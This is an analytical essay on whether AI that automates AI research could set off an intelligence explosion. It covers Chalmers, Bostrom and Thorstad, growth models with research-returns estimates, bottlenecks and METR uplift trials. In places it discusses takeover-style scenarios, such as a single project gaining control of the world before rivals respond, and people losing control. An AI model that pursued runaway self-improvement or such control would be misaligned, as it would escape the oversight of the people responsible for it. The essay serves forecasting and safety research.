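He admits that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that replaces intelligence with two abilities, one that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, and a large enough gain in programming always brings some gain in reasoning, then both abilities will explode. The first ability doesn't have to amplify itself forever, or in every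 possible kind of machine, since a hundredfold gain in one kind would be enough. The process could even start with systems below the human level if they were good enough at improving themselves.

In this version, an explosion can fail in three ways. G may stop amplifying itself, H may not rise with G, or people and machines may decide not to continue. Chalmers thought the last was the most likely obstacle. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then probably build it first.

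### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom starts from the moment when someone has built human-level AI and asks how long it will take to become radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His model is

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimisation power, the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. R is recalcitrance, the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide for an online reading group on the book, notes that the equation is true by definition. All the substance is in what Bostrom says about O and R.

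He expects O to increase once AI reaches the human level, because success will attract money and researchers, and to increase faster still after what he calls the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He expects R to hold steady or fall. If O grows in proportion to I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as well, growth is faster than exponential.

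In his main example, people put in a constant effort c and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can only produce regular doublings if each extra unit of capacity gets easier to add in proportion to the capacity already there, so R = 1/I. At the crossover the system starts to contribute as much effort as the people do, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling then takes 7.5 months rather than 18. Capacity reaches a thousand times its starting value shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is called hyperbolic. No real system can do this, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, which could be after a thousandfold gain or a threefold one.

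Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that an AI would be easy to improve. For example, a new AI could read everything people have written, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* finds these reasons weak because such gains happen only once, and developers would probably have used them up on the way to human-level AI. This has happened with reading, since developers train language models on much of the internet long before the models can do research. It also questions whether extra effort speeds up progress much. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980 and then fell back, but the curves tracking progress in those technologies hardly changed.

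### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*), divides the hypothesis he disputes into three claims. The first is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement. The second is that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period. The third is that it will continue until there is a fundamental discontinuity in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

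He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the predicted growth in intelligence. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, since intelligence that rose by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. An explosion also requires fast growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Now, near the end of 2026, it is a little more than 8 billion.

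In an online discussion of *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the paper, one reader asked why the growth had to be "sustained", when a few days of it might be enough for people to lose control. Thorstad's definition requires growth through many multiples, however long that takes, so a few days would be enough if they contained enough generations. The reader's objection would be fair if "sustained" referred to time.

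### His five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the rule that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence, require extraordinary evidence. The rule sets how much evidence believers need, but it is not evidence against them, and the starting probability depends on what one compares the claim with. Another commenter on *Summary* argued that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so continued hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. Thorstad disputes that reading of economic history. Even if it is right, growth in the whole economy is only indirect evidence about the intelligence of individual machines. A low starting probability seems fair for the exact hypothesis he examines, but less fair for the broader claim that AI will greatly speed up research.

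His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. Whoever is fishing catches the easy ones first, and the harder ones remain. He gives figures for medicines, crops and computer chips that support the general pattern.

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, though Thorstad once concluded in a series of blog posts that it must slow down. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability also doubles the amount of research done in a year. If every doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up. If every doubling takes three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if research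 effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, a condition that economists have stated formally.

The commenter who made this objection to the blog posts added that the paper avoids the mistake. *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a later forum post with the same title, drew the same objection from Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are of course not decisive. He had listed them as one reason for doubt, which believers would need a strong argument to overcome.

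The third reason is bottlenecks. If a process has ten parts that take equal time and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. From this, Thorstad concludes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another that it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The first claim is correct, but the second holds only if the bottleneck takes effect early. A tenfold speed-up of AI research would still fit ten years of progress into one.

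People who replied to Harris's post also doubted that bottlenecks are as rigid as this. One pointed out that developers can often substitute one input for another, for instance by using more computing power to generate data when data runs short. Another, RobertM, objected that by the same argument, bottlenecks should have prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. That comparison is weak because a Go program can play millions of games against itself in a short time, whereas an AI researcher may have to wait for a large training run or a new chip factory.

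The fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of some resource. But he sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to the physical limits of intelligence, and Thorstad doesn't argue that it is. Growth must stop somewhere, but neither of them can say whether it will stop just above the human level or far beyond it.

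Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

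This refutes anyone who equates intelligence with processing power. It is a weaker objection to other believers, because whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. So a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures applies to the sceptic as much as to the believer. The relevant measure for the feedback step is how much better each generation is at producing the next one, and chess ratings and weather forecasts provide very little evidence about that.

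### Turing, the Library of Congress and Moore's law

The rest of Thorstad's case addresses the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers had briefly answered the worry about diminishing returns. He wrote that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that add much more than 10 per cent. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance, even though their design abilities differ only a little.

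Thorstad makes two good objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, it comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Chalmers could argue from design ability alone, but then the machines would have to inherit that ability, and Turing's computers could not design anything.

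Thorstad overstates what Chalmers has to prove. He treats the example as an attempt to show that high returns continue indefinitely, although Chalmers had said they need to last only a limited number of generations. But one observation cannot support 49 generations any better than it supports an infinite number. Chalmers also replied that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. This reply is more promising because it doesn't need the proportionality thesis.

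Thorstad's main objection to Bostrom is that he treats plausible descriptions of progress as evidence for an explosion. Bostrom suggests that an AI could learn a great deal from the Library of Congress, that its owners could buy more hardware, and that engineers could improve the first working copy of a human brain by simplifying it. Thorstad accepts that all of this may well happen, but he sees no reason given to think that the gains would be large enough, or continue for long enough, to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight into software might be enough to turn human-level AI into superintelligence. Thorstad thinks this merely restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

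The complaint is justified, and it fits Tversky and Kahneman's warning about scenarios. To show that an explosion is likely, Bostrom would need to estimate the size of each effect and compare the total with what the conclusion requires, which he mostly doesn't do. But sceptics can make the same mistake. "Some step in AI research will probably resist automation" is also a plausible description, and Thorstad does not estimate how much any particular bottleneck would slow progress.

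Bostrom uses historical data once, to support his assumption that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. He supposes that constant effort doubled capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since doubling chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising.

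Bostrom did get the history wrong, but Thorstad's conclusion depends on a change of units. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, whereas the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed to double capacity. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity doubled about 21 times, rising roughly three-million-fold. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Bostrom's assumption implies a fall by a factor of three million. If a system's capacity to improve itself followed the real figures, its growth would still be faster than exponential.

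Thorstad can reply that more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort needed for each such gain did rise 18-fold, and he is right. But his historical objection then depends on his fifth reason, and it is no more secure than the choice of scale for measuring intelligence.

Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments establish only his weaker claim that its growth assumptions are "undersupported". In an earlier working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called those assumptions "scientifically implausible", so the published wording is an improvement.

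### Is the weaker claim a retreat?

Many defenders now make a weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. In a comment on Harris's post, Sevilla complained that Thorstad had failed to distinguish a very fast takeoff from a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining a singularity as the economy growing more than tenfold in a decade, which requires growth of about 26 per cent a year. He noted that people might still easily control such a world. Thorstad told Sevilla that his paper was about technology and that he was happy to leave economic growth to economists.

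He has been harsher about the philosophers who defend a "weak singularity hypothesis". In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast recorded in October 2025, he accused them of using the word "weak" to back out of what people had said. He said that until very recently, everybody agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth that led to a discontinuity. He finds it telling that those who use the weak definition cite no one for it.

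Thorstad's case that defenders have weakened their claims is stronger on size than on speed. In 2012, in a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" produced by successive generations of machines, which does not require growth to accelerate. Yudkowsky had separated core claims from strong ones five years earlier. The weaker claim about speed is therefore about as old as the philosophical debate. On size, however, Chalmers did insist on machines as far above people as people are above mice, and some of today's defenders do not.

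A person who moves to a weaker claim may be correcting a mistake or avoiding an argument, depending on what they infer from it. Bostrom used a fast takeoff to argue that a single project could gain control of the world before its rivals reacted. Thorstad points out that anyone who gives up the fast takeoff must explain why rivals and governments would not respond in time, and how an AI without extraordinary powers could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. They also need a reason to act now rather than leave the problem to better-informed people later. Someone who adopts the weaker claim is evading these questions unless they argue for Bostrom's conclusions afresh or settle for milder ones, in which case they have changed their mind for good reasons.

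*Rebooting the Singularity*, a lecture abstract, argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Suppose, for example, that a company's models went in six months from finding a few serious software flaws to finding thousands. That would be dangerous even if the models were nowhere near superintelligent and their progress then levelled off.

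Thorstad's five reasons are weaker objections to this position than to Bostrom's. A bottleneck that limits progress to a tenfold speed-up rules out Bostrom's curve, but six months of progress at that speed could still be dangerous. This position is also much less specific than Bostrom's, since "a short time" and "matter for safety" could describe a good deal of ordinary technological progress.

### Where argument runs out

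RobertM asked Thorstad what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would convince him. The paper gives no clear answer, though in one passage Thorstad invites believers to produce a performance measure showing consistent exponential gains. By the time of the podcast, he acknowledged that Epoch AI and others had built models that support faster growth, though he said he was seldom sent them. He also criticised sceptics who say an AI will never do something that one then does six months later.

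Argument alone is enough to reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, because each round of improvement may bring smaller gains. It is also enough to reject the claim that rising difficulty makes an explosion impossible, because research effort may rise faster than the difficulty does.

The rest depends on quantities that nobody can work out from definitions. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its staff would work a little faster too, creating a feedback loop. But if they spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the gain is only 0.05 per cent, too small for the loop to matter. The same calculation for an AI company needs to include how much of its research AI already does, how much faster the whole process runs as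 a result, how long each new generation takes to build, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

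## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Most recent attempts to work out whether research effort can outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in the whole economy. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how modellers have adapted it to AI:

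dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, which modellers usually treat as efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems of a given ability. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A takes a team of constant size about 1.3 times as long as the one before. With human researchers, steady progress therefore requires a workforce that keeps growing.

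Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the software. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient gives a company twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). New chips and data centres take years to build, so modellers often hold C constant. How the growth rate changes then depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

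Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. All the values of r below are λ/β.

Swapping those two numbers changes the result considerably. Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes a year in both cases.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
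|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the right-hand column, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself forever, but there is no explosion.

The equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But adding researchers helps only if they can do the work, and even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would discover very little.

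### Estimating r

If progress is steady while the workforce grows, the extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L or, equivalently, the number of times A doubled divided by the number of times L doubled.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, has the best-known evidence on how hard it is to find new ideas. Against Bostrom, Thorstad used its figure for chips, an 18-fold increase in the research needed for each doubling.

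Despite that increase, r was above 1. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. Each doubling took more research than the last, but a workforce that doubled whenever chip capacity did would have grown far more than was needed to sustain those doublings. The figure is too high for labour alone, because Bloom's team measured research by spending, which also pays for equipment. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, r is lower when only labour increases. The estimate is also based on hardware, and AI software may behave differently.

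In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a study for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI itself, covering computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour and compared its growth with estimates of how fast better software had reduced the computing power needed for training. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9.

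The uncertainty was large. For language models, the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, included values at which progress would slow down.

Counting papers in one field also misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to work in computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing spending from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing spending about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly threefold. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If labour accounts for the rest, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

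These estimates could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some software improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so part of what looks like better software may be due to more chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and counting these could make r higher.

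### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how fast AI might improve after full automation. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress reaches ten times that pace after about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months.

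The arithmetic is right, but r determines only whether progress speeds up. How quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never duplicated one another's work. Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1. If both exponents are half as large, r does not change, but the tenfold pace takes about 32 months to arrive instead of 17. Software would also have to become more than 100,000 times as efficient along the way, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation.

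Chan and colleagues make a claim that is plausible but not strong. They count the 17 months from full automation, which has not happened, and assume that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears. They say that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also doubt that the equation works for extremely large amounts of research labour, since economists have tested it only where growth was a few per cent a year. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence.

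Too much attention to r can also make sceptics overconfident. r describes the long run, but full automation would start with a sudden increase in labour. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this increase by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a research task that takes a person a day. They get about 20 million automated researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

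Suppose labour rises only a thousandfold and the exponents are those in the right-hand column of the table, where r is 0.67. In the model, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast. It then slows down, but returns to its old pace only after about 20 doublings, when software is a million times as efficient. A value of r below 1 therefore does not rule out years of progress in a few months. Something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, might still prevent this.

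### Bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the feedback loop. One is diminishing returns, which λ and β already represent. The others are limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

Hard-to-automate tasks set a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose 5 per cent of the work in AI research cannot be sped up, and AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

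1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

If AI speeds up 95 per cent of research work by a factor of 10, research as a whole runs about 7 times as fast. If the factor is 100, research runs about 17 times as fast, and even if AI does its share instantly, the overall speedup cannot exceed 20 times. If 20 per cent of the work cannot be sped up, the limit is 5 times.

With a 20-fold limit, progress would peak and then slow down. Once research is running at its maximum speed, better software no longer adds usable labour, while ideas continue to get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling then takes about 1.3 times as long as the last. Researchers could delay the slowdown by automating part of the remaining 5 per cent or finding ways to do without it. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can still produce an explosion. They add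 that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

### Chips for experiments

Computing power is the most disputed friction. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million new researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on how well researchers can substitute thinking for experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or learning more from each.

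Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a number called ρ (rho). If ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other, and extra labour eventually stops helping. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. When labour and computing power have equal weight, the limit is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which is 4 for a ρ of −0.5, 32 for −0.2 and about 1,000 for −0.1. A small error in ρ can therefore change the predicted speed-up from modest to enormous, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

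Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far the two inputs can replace each other. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results. Chan and colleagues say the data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do.

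Ho and Whitfill show how much this could lower r. In a common economic model where computing power has two-thirds of the weight and its supply is fixed, they divide r by three. Their central estimates then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. At those lower values, the explosion that had looked likely would die out.

Better software could remove this penalty by reducing the computing power that experiments need. If a model needs half as much computing power to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Each doubling of A would then double both the labour and the number of experiments, and r would return to its original value. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes in support that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

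The reply fails if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. As software improves, the largest training runs also become more effective, and researchers may have to test ideas on ever more capable systems to learn anything useful about the next one. That would cancel out the savings. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which gives the reply some support, but some improvements appear only at large scale. Whether small experiments are informative enough seems to be the most important open question about the mathematical model, because the answer alone can move r from well above 1 to well below it.

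Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion would look less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. Patel has since reported a study he commissioned that compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. It found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than model design did. But most of the gains from data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. AI researchers do this work, so AI could in principle do it too. This answers much of the worry for language models, but it doesn't help in fields such as biology, where new data often have to come from slow and expensive real-world tests.

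### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

When r is above 1, the standard equation predicts that A will become infinite on a particular date, after about 7.7 years in the left-hand column of the table. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Like Bostrom's equation, this one must stop being accurate before then. But Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote.

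Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so growth is faster than exponential if the rate keeps rising. Suppose AI ability rises by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 300 times its original level, but it never becomes infinite. The standard equation cannot produce this pattern, because any exponent of A above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord's simplest alternative is dA/dt = A log A, which grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

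Each improvement in AI takes time to produce the next, because people or AI systems have to design a successor, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote. If each cycle takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each one multiplies A by a finite number, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large those numbers are.

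The growth may also be enormous, in which case its lack of an asymptote would matter little to people living through it. If successive cycles over a year multiply A by 2, 4, 8 and 16, A ends the year at 1,024 times its original level. If the pattern continues for a second year, A reaches about 69 billion times its original level.

Growth can reach infinity in a limited time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. The old calculation about computing speed meets this condition, because each cycle is half as long as the last. Cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI companies can make the cycles arbitrarily short. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving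 pretraining takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. AI progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the cycle and the growth rate rises, making this the only phase that is faster than exponential. When the cycle can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

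The time it takes to train a new model also matters for the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now take three months or more. At the recent pace, software becomes about 1.6 times as efficient in that time, so at ten times the pace it would become about 100 times as efficient. A company that still needed three months to train each model would have to make each one about 100 times as efficient as the last. To avoid such large jumps, it would have to shorten its training runs or find most of its gains in changes that need no new run. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could keep improving the same model after its main training, but they don't know how far that can go.

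Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He divides the extra research productivity an improvement brings by the increase in difficulty it causes. If this ratio is above 1, improvements grow from one cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. When the ratio is 2, the effect of an improvement can at most double in each cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Growth can be faster only if the cycles get shorter. The ratio can also fall below 1 as research gets harder, which would end the acceleration.

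None of this makes rapid self-improvement safe, as Ord stresses. A proof that AI progress cannot reach infinity is a good argument against predictions of a literal mathematical singularity, but it hardly affects forecasts that years of progress will happen in months.

### Naam's missing factor of five to ten

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates from the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

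To illustrate the size of this gap, suppose a loop just sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. In a loop with a fifth of that strength, a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and the total never exceeds 12.5 per cent. With a tenth of the strength, the total is about 11 per cent. AI progress could still be fast, but people, money and new chips would have to drive most of it.

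Smith summarises Naam's reasons for his conclusion. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each improvement in AI speeds up research less than the last, and faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. In a later post, he argued that large teams of AI agents are less effective than many people think. This challenges the assumption that L = C × A, since a million copies of an AI may do much less than a million times the work of one.

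Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that nine economists published in July 2026. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described its numerical estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in AI models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and the strength of the loop depends directly on that. They describe several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

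Chan and colleagues cite the same paper in saying that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, so they largely agree with Naam about the present. But they think newer systems are probably approaching that level, while Naam expects no sudden explosion soon.

They disagree mainly about whether the loop will get much stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but his data come from companies where people still do or direct much of the work. Under the bottleneck arithmetic, research would run twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. It would run five times as fast if AI did 80 per cent, and 20 times as fast at 95 per cent. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work, a loop could look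 weak until shortly before it became strong.

The same arithmetic can also support Naam's argument. The last few tasks matter most, and they are last because they are hard to automate. If AI struggles with long projects or with judging which results matter, companies could stay at 80 per cent automation for years and never see the larger gains.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will soon be able to do those tasks. Patel thinks AI systems may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main evidence is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years.

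The comparison is a good reason to doubt that today's failures on research tasks will last. It is less convincing about what happens after automation, because an AI can write and check a proof using only the computers it runs on, while an AI doing AI research may also need thousands of chips for weeks to test an idea. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replied that many such measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He is right that they exist, but a company could improve its scores on them without making its AI better at research.

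Naam's observation that progress was not accelerating now looks weaker than the rest of his case. He made it before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Salvaggio reports attributed about 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has sped up. They argue that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But ideas about chips also got harder to find, and r was still about 5. Rising costs show that β is above zero, but the sceptics' case requires β to be larger than λ.

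Accelerating progress does not show that the loop can sustain itself either. In Burtsev's model, AI progress can be fast while the effects of each improvement die away, and a self-sustaining loop can at first look like ordinary progress. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will explode unless we already know the form of the equation. Naam's figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that a runaway process has already begun, but a weak guide to what will happen once AI does nearly all of the research. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that researchers need better data.

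AI companies already have some of the data needed to estimate r better. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would be a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion. But a test at the scale of the largest models needs as much computing power as training one of them, so very few organisations could run it.

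## Measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research

The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would test whether AI research can accelerate itself. Most existing measurements are simpler. They estimate how much faster people work with AI tools, a factor that researchers call uplift. If a programmer with AI does in one hour what used to take two, the uplift is 2. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure uplift, and METR has run two of them on software developers, whose work overlaps with much of what AI researchers do.

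### Two trials with experienced developers

The first trial used data from February to June 2025. METR recruited experienced open-source developers and asked them to list tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer on average with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). However, according to Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

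The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, which are far better. The developers' mistake still matters because many later estimates of uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent increase in time.

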